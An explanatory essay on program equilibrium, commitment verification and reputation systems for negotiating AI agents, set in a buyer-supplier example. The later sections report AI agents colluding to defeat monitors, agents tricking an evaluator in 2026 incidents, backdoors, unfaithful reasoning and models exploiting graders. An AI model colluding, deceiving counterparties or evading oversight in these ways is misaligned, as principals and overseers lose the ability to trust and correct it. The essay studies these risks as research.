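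The experiment is only a partial test of program equilibrium. The agents' programs analysed the other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents relied more on the results of earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they soon settled on simple strategies that answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, which agents that meet repeatedly can use without seeing any code. The results also come from ten runs per pairing with a single model, and a more capable model might deceive more successfully or be harder to deceive.

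Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to coordination tasks in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. A language model repeatedly rewrote each agent's program in response to the other's code. They report that this worked in several simple coordination games and in a cooperative food-gathering game. Agents with shared interests have little reason to write misleading code, so these results are weaker evidence about agents whose interests may conflict, such as a buyer and a supplier.

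### Strategies in plain English

Once a program relies on a language model to interpret the other side's code, the code may be unnecessary. Glass therefore replaced the programs with short documents in plain English. In this Open-Strategy Dictator Game, the dictator either splits a sum of 60 equally with the other player or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each player takes both roles.

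The nine documents contain about 500 words in total. One, called Selfish, reads in full "I always TAKE." Another, called Mirror, shares with the recipient if and only if the recipient would share with Mirror. Glass assumes that extra money matters less to a player that already has more. On the game's scale, sharing lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 points and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions needed to match every strategy with every other and with itself. Mirror came first with 59.1 points, Generous, which always shares, came eighth with 48.1, and Selfish came last with 40.4. Six of the nine strategies were weakly dominated, meaning some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The other three each shared with some recipients and took from others. As in the games between programs, a population of only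 selfish agents is still an equilibrium. Sharing also has to create enough value. Selfishness won when Glass lowered the payoff from sharing to less than half the payoff from taking.

Two strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, punished each other even though both reward cooperation. Cooperation coalition takes from players that share with selfish ones, because such sharing rewards selfishness. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Each therefore breaks the other's rule. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent could likewise understand each other's rules perfectly and still fail to cooperate because they disagree about how to treat a third party.

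The choice of model made little difference to the decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. But the strategies depend on the model in a way that DupocBot doesn't, since a theorem guarantees that two DupocBots cooperate. When two Mirrors meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their rules, so the rules alone don't determine the outcome. The models chose sharing, which Glass calls "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". The Mirrors cooperate because the model that applies their rules tends to read them generously.

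In the tournament, a model that belonged to neither player applied both documents. In a deal between companies, the buyer would need assurance that the supplier's published strategy governs its agent. If each side's model applied that side's document, the supplier's model might depart from the text. The documents in the tournament were also honest descriptions of simple rules. A supplier with more at stake could write one to manipulate the model that reads it, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found with agent cards.

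### The short program and the model that wrote it

In the theorems about CliqueBot and DupocBot, one side verifies a short program. The language model that chose or wrote the program could have any aims. Suppose the supplier's agent runs on Miceli-Barone and colleagues' profit-trained Qwen3-8B, which became less honest as it learned to bargain. If the agent submits DupocBot, and DupocBot actually controls the supplier's action, the buyer is as safe in that one exchange as it would be with an honest model. The buyer's agent can ignore the model's values because the model no longer makes the decision.

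The buyer's agent can learn very little about the supplier's model from the program. A selfish agent has good reason to submit DupocBot, since it earns more that way, so the buyer's agent can't conclude that the supplier's agent is trustworthy in general. The same model may mislead the buyer in messages before the exchange or in the next negotiation, for which it can submit a different program. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the agents rewrote their programs every round.

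The buyer's agent can't usefully apply DupocBot's method to the model itself. Lin and colleagues explain that a neural network's behaviour is spread over millions of numbers that mean nothing to another agent, and that different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Giving one network's weights to another as input would also take an enormous amount of computation. Even for ordinary code, no general method can decide how every possible program will behave. DupocBot handles this by refusing to cooperate with programs it can't analyse, which would almost certainly include a large language model.

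If the submitted program asks a language model what to do, the buyer's agent can verify that the program sends the question and follows the answer, but it still can't prove what the answer will be. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner recommend programs partly because others can verify them formally, but they didn't formally verify the code their agents wrote.

A program can guarantee only the actions it carries out itself. In the data exchange, DupocBot could release the supplier's production schedule once it had proved that the buyer's agent would cooperate. But if the supplier's language model had prepared the file, the buyer's agent would know only that DupocBot would send it. The theorems assume that "cooperate" means sending genuine data, and DupocBot cannot check whether the schedule is true.

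## Commitments when the other agent's code is hidden or may be false

DupocBot protects the buyer only if the program it reads is the program that acts. Suppose the supplier sends the text of DupocBot but lets DefectBot choose which file to release. The buyer's DupocBot reads the text, finds a valid proof that such a program would cooperate, and releases the order forecast. The proof does not apply to DefectBot, so the buyer loses 1,000 dollars and the supplier gains 3,000.

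### Whether the code shown is the code that acts

Open-source game theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that each program receives the other's true text. Some researchers who study conflict between advanced AI systems have similarly hoped that two such systems could exchange copies of themselves, and that each could inspect the other's copy until it understood what the other had committed to do. Critics asked how the recipient would know that it had a true copy. The researchers granted that the optimistic case can be overstated, and that they knew of no paper that really explained how an agent could get enough evidence that a copy was true. They had assumed that very capable systems might solve this problem in ways people can't foresee. But such systems might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other, and the researchers didn't know whether verification or deception would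 have the advantage.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out the same obstacle for the programs they design. Remote attestation partly overcomes it, since a hardware report can show that a particular short program is running on a particular machine.

#### Other programs, copies and later changes

Proof that one program is running doesn't rule out others. In the data exchange, the supplier's attested program might send a genuine production schedule, as promised, while a second program on another machine uses the buyer's forecast to plan a price rise.

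To rule this out, the buyer's agent would have to know how much computing power the supplier has. A supplier that can rent more servers within minutes has no fixed capacity to measure. If the supplier's machines did have a fixed total capacity $A$ and the agreed program needed $B$, the buyer's agent could in principle demand the answer to a puzzle that is hard to solve, easy to check and uses up the remaining $A-B$. But the supplier might know a faster way to solve the puzzle, which would leave it with capacity to spare. The supplier would also have to stop its other work during the negotiation, which few companies would accept. This approach makes more sense for a very short exchange, or where one side is powerful enough to impose it.

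Copies raise a similar difficulty, because the supplier's agent could open itself to inspection while another copy stays offline, set to start after some event. The buyer's agent would need to account for every copy. The inspected agent also takes a risk, because whoever receives its code and weights can study them for weaknesses.

An agent can also change after the inspection, or act before it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that capable agents might rebuild themselves to be easier to read so that they could make better deals. Even so, it would take a lot of effort to check that an agent hadn't secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. For example, the supplier's agent might have scheduled a message to the sales department and then deleted every trace of the plan from its own memory.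 One reader of the essay replied that verifying a neural network may be enough if the agent commits in advance to using that network, for instance through a blockchain. This deals with later changes for the decision that the network controls, but not with anything the agent set in motion earlier.

### Partial transparency

Agents will often know something about each other without knowing everything. The buyer's agent might be able to put questions to the supplier's agent, or might know only that both run on models from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of its text. A belief is a list of the programs that the other side may have submitted, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief a player's program receives:

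$$\tau_i:\Sigma\to\Delta(\Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the set of available programs and $\Delta(\Sigma)$ is the set of possible beliefs about them. If the supplier submits the program $\pi$, the buyer's program receives the belief $\tau_{\text{buyer}}(\pi)$. Under full transparency, this belief gives $\pi$ a probability of 1. Under no transparency, it is the same whatever the supplier submits.

DupocBot needs a new rule for this setting, because the other agent's program is now uncertain. The adapted version adds up the probabilities of all the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed caution level $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8, and the belief assigns probability 0.6 to DupocBot, 0.25 to CooperateBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. The total for cooperative programs is 0.85, so the buyer's program cooperates. If the supplier has in fact submitted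 DefectBot, the buyer loses 1,000 dollars, so the adapted version can be exploited, unlike the original DupocBot.

#### Undetectable deviations

The supplier's choice of program can affect the buyer's action only through the belief that the buyer's program receives. The supplier has what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing that belief. Formally, for every program $\pi$ it might submit, every belief $\mu$ its program might receive and every action $x$, there must be a program $\rho$ in $\Sigma$ such that

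$$\tau_{\text{buyer}}(\rho)=\tau_{\text{buyer}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{run}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)=x.$$

The left-hand condition means $\rho$ looks exactly like $\pi$ to the buyer, and the right-hand one means $\rho$ takes the action the supplier wants. Full transparency rules this out because the buyer can then tell any two programs apart.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides have undetectable deviations, reading each other's programs achieves nothing. Let $\mathrm{PE}^{\tau}(G)$ be the program equilibria of a game $G$ in which each side submits a single program, and let $\mathrm{NE}(G)$ be the Nash equilibria of the original game in which each side picks a single action. Then

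$$\mathrm{outcomes}\big(\mathrm{PE}^{\tau}(G)\big)=\mathrm{NE}(G).$$

To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but the supplier would gain by taking a different action $x$ while the buyer's action stayed the same. The supplier could then switch to a program that plays $x$ but that the buyer can't distinguish from the original. The buyer's program would receive the same belief as before and take the same action, so the supplier would gain from the switch. This contradicts the assumption that the programs are in equilibrium, so no such $x$ exists. The same reasoning applies to the buyer. Each action is therefore a best reply to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, any Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when both sides submit programs that ignore their input and play their part of it.

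If even one agent's code is hidden, the only equilibrium left in the data exchange is for both sides to send worthless files. Duclaux and colleagues show that a player whose deviations can't be detected always plays its best reply, which for the supplier is to defect. The buyer can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting, so it won't cooperate alone and lose 1,000 dollars. The buyer would gain nothing by publishing all of its own code if the supplier's stayed hidden.

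In practice, a verifier may know an agent only through tests. Suppose the buyer's agent sends the supplier's agent 500 test messages and cooperates if all the answers are satisfactory. Many programs give the same 500 answers, including some that defect on the message that matters, and the supplier can submit one of these without changing the test results. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the agent can't distinguish test inputs from real ones. Models that recognise evaluations raise the same concern.

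The theorem assumes that every program in $\Sigma$ is equally easy to submit. A real supplier would have to build or train the substitute, which might fail or leave evidence. Testing can therefore still be useful against a supplier who lacks the skill or money to prepare a substitute.

### How much the agents need to know

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information cooperation requires. They used the same eight programs and the payoffs of the data exchange, and varied the transparency level $t$, the share of the initial uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits of information, so at $t=0.5$ the signal provides 1.5 bits on average.

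The researchers tried two kinds of signal. Programs tend to be mistaken for each other under behavioural signals if they take the same actions against the same opponents, and under syntactic signals if their code looks alike. At each level of transparency, the researchers calculated which equilibria exist and simulated 1,000 populations in which the more successful programs spread. The equilibria show how much cooperation is sustainable, and the simulations show how much of it successful programs would actually reach.

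With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency $t=0.47$ was mutual defection. At $t=0.48$, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation appeared.

| Caution level $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signals | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
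| Syntactic signals | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Above these levels, full cooperation and mutual defection were both equilibria, but the populations always reached full cooperation. Below them, the populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycled without settling and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time.

More cautious programs needed more information to cooperate, and programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. A buyer's agent with that rule would never cooperate with a language model that it couldn't read completely. A less cautious agent can cooperate with less information, but it will occasionally lose to a program that only looks cooperative.

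These thresholds apply to eight very simple programs, and nobody knows where they would lie for language models. They also depend on the unsolved problem in logic that affects DupocBot's contests with DBot and EBot. If the answer is the opposite of what Duclaux and colleagues assumed, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The researchers have not proved that more transparency helps in every game. Their signals are vague but never misleading, because each belief gives the true program at least as much probability as any other. The experiments therefore don't cover a supplier that presents false code, which could make the buyer's agent confident of the wrong program.

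### Disclosing a secret only to a committed partner

So far the agents have been uncertain about each other's programs. In the price negotiation, the buyer also has a secret ceiling of 50 dollars, and the supplier has a secret floor of 40. DiGiovanni and Clifton study programs that examine the other side's commitments and then decide whether to reveal such a secret.

In one example, two countries dispute territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 2 knows whether its own army is strong, but country 1 thinks it is probably weak, so it makes an offer that country 2 will reject if the army is strong. Both countries would then suffer losses in the war. Country 2 could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak point,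 but it wouldn't risk guessing, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

Conditional disclosure removes the dilemma. Country 2 reveals everything, but only to a country 1 whose program is already committed to a fair division and no attack. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's basic version, each side $i$ submits a commitment device $d_i$, and decides whether to disclose its secret to side $j$ by the rule

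$$y_{ij}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if side } j \text{ submitted the agreed device } d_j,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If every side has submitted the agreed device, the devices reveal all the secrets and every side carries out the agreed actions. If one side has submitted something else, the others withhold their secrets from it and punish it. In the parts negotiation, the buyer's device could reveal its ceiling only to a supplier's device that reveals its floor and then sets the price halfway between them, at 45 dollars.

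DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others punished it as hard as they could. These include efficient outcomes, in which no side could do better without another doing worse. In ordinary bargaining, by contrast, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that efficiency is in general impossible when a buyer and a seller have private information and can lie about it.

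The basic version has the same weakness as CliqueBot, since it rejects any device other than the exact one agreed. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's program so that it also handles secrets. With probability $\varepsilon$ it discloses its secret unconditionally, and otherwise it runs the other program to see whether that program discloses and cooperates. No side can gain more by deviating than

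$$\delta=u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right),$$

where $u$ is the largest payoff any side can get. If that is 10 dollars a part and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the most a side could gain by deviating is about 20 cents. The programs can't tell how deep they are in the chain of simulations. This matters because a program that knew it was inside a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real exchange.

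All of this relies on strong assumptions. The devices must really control what each side does, so conditional disclosure doesn't answer the authenticity objection. The sides also need a shared source of random numbers and a prior agreement on the target outcome. The most important assumption is that a side can withhold its secret but can't disclose a false one. A price ceiling is harder to verify than the number of tanks an army has. The manufacturer could show a signed instruction that limits its agent to 46 dollars and still be willing to approve 50 if the talks failed.

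Showing the code may also reveal the secret. If the ceiling is written in the program that the supplier's agent reads, the supplier learns it before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. They also imagine a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other's full code and report only their decisions. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on something another agent had refused to disclose. They present both ideas as directions for research, and say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for the full scheme.

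### Commitments enforced from outside

An outside party or device can sometimes enforce an agent's commitments even if nobody can read the agent's code. The other agent then has to trust the enforcement and know which actions it covers.

#### Arbitrators

Agents that can't interpret each other might rely on a far more capable system to do it for them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes an arbitrator that several agents would build together, so that none of them could secretly bias it. It would examine an agent's history and internal workings and report whether the agent intends to keep a commitment. This arbitrator couldn't enforce the commitment, so an agent that passes could still break it later. An arbitrator with the power to punish broken commitments would give agents a reason to keep them, but many agents might not accept one.

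Nobody knows how much more capable than its subjects the arbitrator would have to be. The essay points out that humans, with about 86 billion neurons, still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm that has 302. A reader objected that biologists know how the worm's neurons are connected but not how strong the connections are, whereas an AI system could share all its weights. The arbitrator would also be expensive, so the agents would pay for it only if the deals it made possible were worth more than it cost.

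A less demanding alternative is to pass trust along a chain. If agent A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, A and C can deal with each other through B, though their assurance is limited by B's honesty and judgement.

#### Automatic mechanisms

A simple device can carry out a commitment in a way everyone understands. The essay's examples include Soviet nuclear systems that sensors alone could presumably trigger, and companies that make investments they can't reverse. The device ties one response to one event and leaves the agent free to do everything else, including acting beforehand to prevent the event or make it harmless.

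Such devices can't adapt to what their designers overlooked. Unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly set off nuclear launches by mistake. A rule simple enough for everyone to check also can't express most commercial agreements. The essay concludes that the simplest devices suit threats better than trade. More elaborate ways of proving a commitment usually need the other side's help, and the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it.

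A company can also delegate to an agent whose own incentives make a promise believable. For example, a manager whose job is to keep the company in a market will fight a new competitor even when this lowers profits. But the competitor needs evidence that the company can't overrule the manager, so the promise's credibility then depends on the principal rather than the agent.

A wrapper can serve a similar purpose for AI agents whose code is secret. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* uses one for Stag Hunt games. Suppose the buyer and the supplier could both switch to a new ordering system. Each gains 4,000 dollars if both switch, 3,000 if it keeps the old system, and nothing if it switches alone. Both do best if they switch together, but an agent that thinks the other is less than 75 per cent likely to switch does better to keep the old system.

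In Ondras's design, each agent declares to the wrapper that it will cooperate or defect, and the declaration is binding. A proof checked in Lean shows that declaring cooperation never leaves an agent worse off than declaring defection, and sometimes leaves it better off. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium that no other outcome improves on. The result also holds for games with more than two players.

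The theorem doesn't cover a Prisoner's Dilemma such as the data exchange. It also assumes a trusted oracle, meaning a source that always reports the truth to the wrapper. Ondras only sketches how hardware attestation or digital credentials might fill that role. The agents no longer have to read each other's code, but they still have to establish that the oracle is honest.

#### Collateral and contracts

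A deposit gives an agent a reason to keep a promise without revealing anything about its code. If an agent gains $g$ by cheating, and somebody establishes the breach with probability $p$, a deposit $S$ deters an agent that cares only about money when

$$pS>g.$$

In the data exchange, sending a worthless file always saves 1,000 dollars. If an inspector recognises every worthless file, any deposit above 1,000 dollars is enough. If the inspector recognises only one in four, the deposit has to exceed 4,000.

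The same calculation shows why deposits are a poor way to deter misuse of the price ceiling. Misuse could earn the supplier 3,900 dollars on an order of 1,000 parts. If a buyer could prove it one time in a hundred, the deposit would have to exceed 390,000 dollars, more than eight times the value of the order at 46 dollars a part.

Escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the seller meets the conditions, also needs someone to decide whether the seller has met them. A completed payment doesn't show that the buyer received what it paid for. An automatic escrow program could confirm that a file arrived on time and has the expected hash, but not that the production schedule in the file is true.

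An ordinary contract can cover matters that no program can check, because a court can hear evidence and interpret vague terms. It binds the company behind the agent, but the agent can still break the terms, and the company may then have to pay. Like a deposit, a contract does little to deter a breach that the other side can't discover.

#### Reputation

The prospect of future business can also discourage cheating. Suppose the buyer and the supplier expect another round of the data exchange with probability $w$ after each one, and each stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated. An honest supplier earns 2,000 dollars a round, for an expected total of $2{,}000/(1-w)$ dollars, while one that cheats earns 3,000 dollars once and nothing afterwards. The supplier therefore earns more by being honest only if $w$ is above one third.

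Good conduct in small deals is weak evidence of good conduct in large ones. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that almost any agent with long-term plans would be honest while the stakes are low. When one deal is large enough to end the relationship, the agent has little future business left to protect. A reader replied that the effect partly corrects itself, because if honesty in small matters earned no trust, fewer dishonest agents would bother with it, and it would become better evidence. The reader added that agents can split one large deal into many small ones, which keeps the value of future business high.

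An agent dealing with a stranger needs a record of others' experiences with that stranger. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes keeping this record on a blockchain, in three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent identifier, the reputation registry holds ratings, and the validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. These checks could come from parties that repeat the job and stake money on the answer, or from a TEE.

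In a later draft of the standard from Ethereum, an agent that accepted a task would authorise its client to rate it from 0 to 100. The version now in use requires no such authorisation and sets practically no limits on scores. The draft also states that the registry "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious," and it leaves deposits and penalties to other systems. In *ERC-8004*, the forum thread about the proposal, one contributor argued that a simple deposit without a way to settle disputes would be too weak for most uses.

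The registries for identity and reputation opened on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every entry up to 13 May on Ethereum and two other blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
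| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers that look coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents were placeholders. The ratings also mixed incompatible quantities, such as scores out of five, scores out of 100 and revenue in dollars. Anyone with a blockchain address could submit a rating without having used the agent, and a single rating could push an agent's average to almost any value. Owners are not allowed to rate their own agents, but the registry checks only the address, so an owner can get around the rule by using a different one.

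Xiong and colleagues identified coordinated reviewers mainly by tracing their addresses to a common source of funds. Shared funding suggests that one party controls the addresses but doesn't prove it, so the percentages may include some independent reviewers. But the case against the ratings doesn't depend on those percentages. If a dishonest supplier can buy a high average rating for a few cents, such a rating barely changes the odds that a supplier is honest.

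The sums were still small. On Base, the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents, already 259 times the cost of a rating. An order worth 46,000 dollars would create a far greater incentive to manipulate a score, and doing so would cost no more. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verified payment or task, and that the cost of influencing a score rise with the value at stake. Evidence of payment would show that a sale took place, but not that the rating was fair.

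Even if the ratings were honest, a supplier could change the agent's model or instructions and keep the same identifier. The owner can also sell the identifier, which is a token, so a buyer's agent may be reading ratings that another agent earned. The validation registry, which could have held stronger evidence, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

### When agents cooperate against their principals

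Agents that can verify each other can also use this ability against the people they work for. Suppose the supplier has one agent that negotiates and another that checks the negotiator for unauthorised promises. Each could gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would do better if neither reported than if both reported. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. If the two agents can read each other's programs, mutual silence can become an equilibrium, just as exchanging genuine data can.

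Several methods for overseeing AI rely on agents that criticise or monitor each other, and these methods fail if the agents protect one another. This concern motivates Duclaux and colleagues' work. When agents oversee each other, collusion becomes stable at the transparency thresholds. For programs with a caution level of 0.8, a signal that removes just under half of the uncertainty was enough to reach the threshold.

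One reply is that cooperation and collusion differ in whose interests they harm. Duclaux and colleagues define collusion as coordination that benefits the agents by their own, possibly misaligned, preferences but defeats the purpose of the arrangement they work under. By this definition, the two monitoring agents collude when they stay silent, because their principal loses by it. The data exchange isn't collusion, since both companies want it to succeed. In a further case, agents for rival suppliers could form a price cartel by verifying each other's pricing programs and holding the price at 49 dollars, which would benefit both principals at the buyer's expense.

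The reply is right about what makes collusion wrong, but it doesn't help prevent collusion. The programs and payoffs can be identical in all these cases, so a proof that two programs will cooperate doesn't show who is harmed by their cooperation, and someone outside the pair has to judge that.

The theorem on undetectable deviations suggests that an overseer could let each agent report the other without the other's program detecting it in advance. If both agents can do this and each gains by reporting, mutual silence can't be an equilibrium of a single encounter. The buyer and the supplier, by contrast, want each other's deviations to be visible. Duclaux and colleagues accordingly treat the amount agents learn about each other as something designers should control. The right amount may differ between a company's trading agents and its monitors.

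The method fails if the agents have no individual reason to report. Silence is then an equilibrium of the original game, and it remains one no matter how little the agents know about each other. Duclaux and colleagues point to accounts of the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, apparently against their individual interest.

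## What can be shown about an agent's values

A deposit or a short program can make one action by the supplier's agent predictable, whatever its model's values. Those values still affect everything else the agent does, such as how it later uses information it picked up or how it handles situations no rule covers. In the example, the claim is that the supplier's agent would leave the buyer's ceiling alone even if nothing compelled it to. Otsuka and colleagues list a related problem, "semantic intent verification", among five gaps that current technology and regulation leave open, and doubt that more engineering alone will close them.

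The easiest evidence for an agent to give about its values is its own word, but saying "I am aligned" proves little, because a misaligned agent that wants the deal will say it too. A signature on the statement proves only who made it. Some agents may also sincerely but wrongly believe that they are aligned, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't make the statement reliable.

An admission against an agent's own interest is more credible than a reassurance. Few selling agents would falsely say "I'll use the most you'd pay to set the price", because they would lose the buyer's trust. Researchers have begun to measure how accurately language models report on themselves.

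### How well models describe themselves

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of a habit without naming it. One version learned to take the riskier of two gambles, and another learned to write code with security holes. When the researchers asked the models about themselves, the first described itself as risk-seeking and the second described its code as insecure. The training examples contained no such descriptions, so the reports reflected something the models had learned about their own conduct.

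The researchers also trained models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. These models had some ability to report that their behaviour depended on a trigger, but by default they couldn't identify the trigger. A supplier's model with a backdoor might therefore give a buyer's agent a warning too vague to act on.

A very small change to a model is enough to produce this kind of self-knowledge. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single adapter of the simplest type will do. Such an adapter changes a table of weights $W$ to

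$$W'=W+ba^{\mathsf T},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two lists of numbers. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values had the same effect on its behaviour as the adapter. The self-knowledge was also specific to each subject. A model that describes its attitude to risk correctly may therefore be a poor witness about its honesty in negotiations.

The earlier study *Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether a model knows things about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour can't easily learn. The researchers trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether an answer would favour the short or the long term, and trained other models to make the same predictions from records of that behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on Llama's record, was correct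 31.8 per cent of the time. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and a model's predictions about itself are weak evidence of how it will behave if only about half are correct.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested self-reports against a fact the experimenter controlled. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

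*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the price ceiling problem. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a supplier's agent could similarly read a ceiling of 50 dollars, raise its quote, and give an explanation that refers only to the cost of steel.

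### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to train models to report on themselves more truthfully. After its main answer, the model writes a confession about whether it did what it was supposed to do. Training rewards the main answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities, but rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated and admits it keeps the reward for the cheating and gets another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in without losing anything.

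OpenAI tried the method on a range of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. In some tests designed to elicit cheating, it reported nearly 90 per cent of its violations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*.

The 4.4 per cent is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it concealed or overlooked 4.4 out of every 20 violations, or 22 per cent. If it also never confessed by mistake when it had behaved well, the absence of a confession would multiply the odds of good behaviour by $1/0.22$, or about 4.5. That is useful evidence, and far better than the claim "I am aligned" from a model not trained to confess, but much misconduct could still go undetected.

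Confessions work best when the model knows that it has misbehaved. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* reports that most failed confessions came from confusion, often over ambiguous instructions, and few from deliberate deception. If a model states something false but believes it, it has nothing to confess. The buyer's ceiling could also influence a quote without the supplier's model registering it, as the hints seem to have influenced the models that Chen and colleagues tested. A sincere confession would then leave out that influence.

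The training also depends on a grader that can recognise an honest confession. In one experiment, OpenAI had a weaker model grade both the answers and the confessions, and the stronger model learned to exploit weaknesses in the grading. Barak and colleagues argue that models are less likely to exploit the reward for honesty than the reward for a good answer, because admitting the truth is easier to reward reliably than good work in general.

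OpenAI could measure the rate of missed confessions because it ran the tests and could inspect what the model had done. The buyer's agent usually can't do either. The supplier also controls the training and the messages, so it could train its model to confess to its own staff but deny everything to customers, or leave the confession out of what it sends. The method is most useful to a principal who wants to know what its own agent did.

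### From true weights to values

Suppose the supplier hands over the model's weights, and the buyer's agent has good evidence that these are the weights in use. The agent can then run the model as often as it likes and inspect every number inside it. The argument that this access still doesn't settle what the model values has four premises.

1. An agent's values show in how it would act across many situations, including ones that nobody has tried.
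2. No general procedure can decide, for every program, how it will act across all inputs.
3. A model can contain behaviour that no feasible examination of its weights would reveal.
4. The methods that do find hidden goals can't yet show that a model has none.

The first premise explains why a test can only sample a model's behavior, and hardly anyone disputes it. The other three premises vary widely in how much they establish about a real language model.

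#### Rice's theorem

The second premise rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. For any such property, no procedure always finishes and always correctly determines whether a given program has it.

The proof uses an older result. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Now suppose that somebody had a procedure for deciding whether a pricing program ever charges the buyer's full ceiling. Take any program $P$ and build a new one, $Q$, with two steps:

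1. Run $P$ and ignore its result.
2. Quote the buyer's full ceiling.

If $P$ stops, $Q$ reaches its second step and overcharges, but if $P$ runs forever, $Q$ never quotes anything. Deciding whether $Q$ overcharges would therefore decide whether $P$ stops, which Turing proved impossible in general. The same construction works for other properties of this kind.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. A program that always quotes 46 dollars obviously never charges 50, and DupocBot provably cooperates with its own copy. A verifier can also reject any program it can't analyse, as DupocBot does.

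A language model's size is a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. A model that accepts a limited amount of text and writes a reply of limited length always stops, so in principle a verifier could try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and messages of 1,000 tokens, that would mean checking

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000}=10^{5{,}000}$$

messages. For an agent that can also write and run programs or store unlimited notes, the theorem becomes relevant again.
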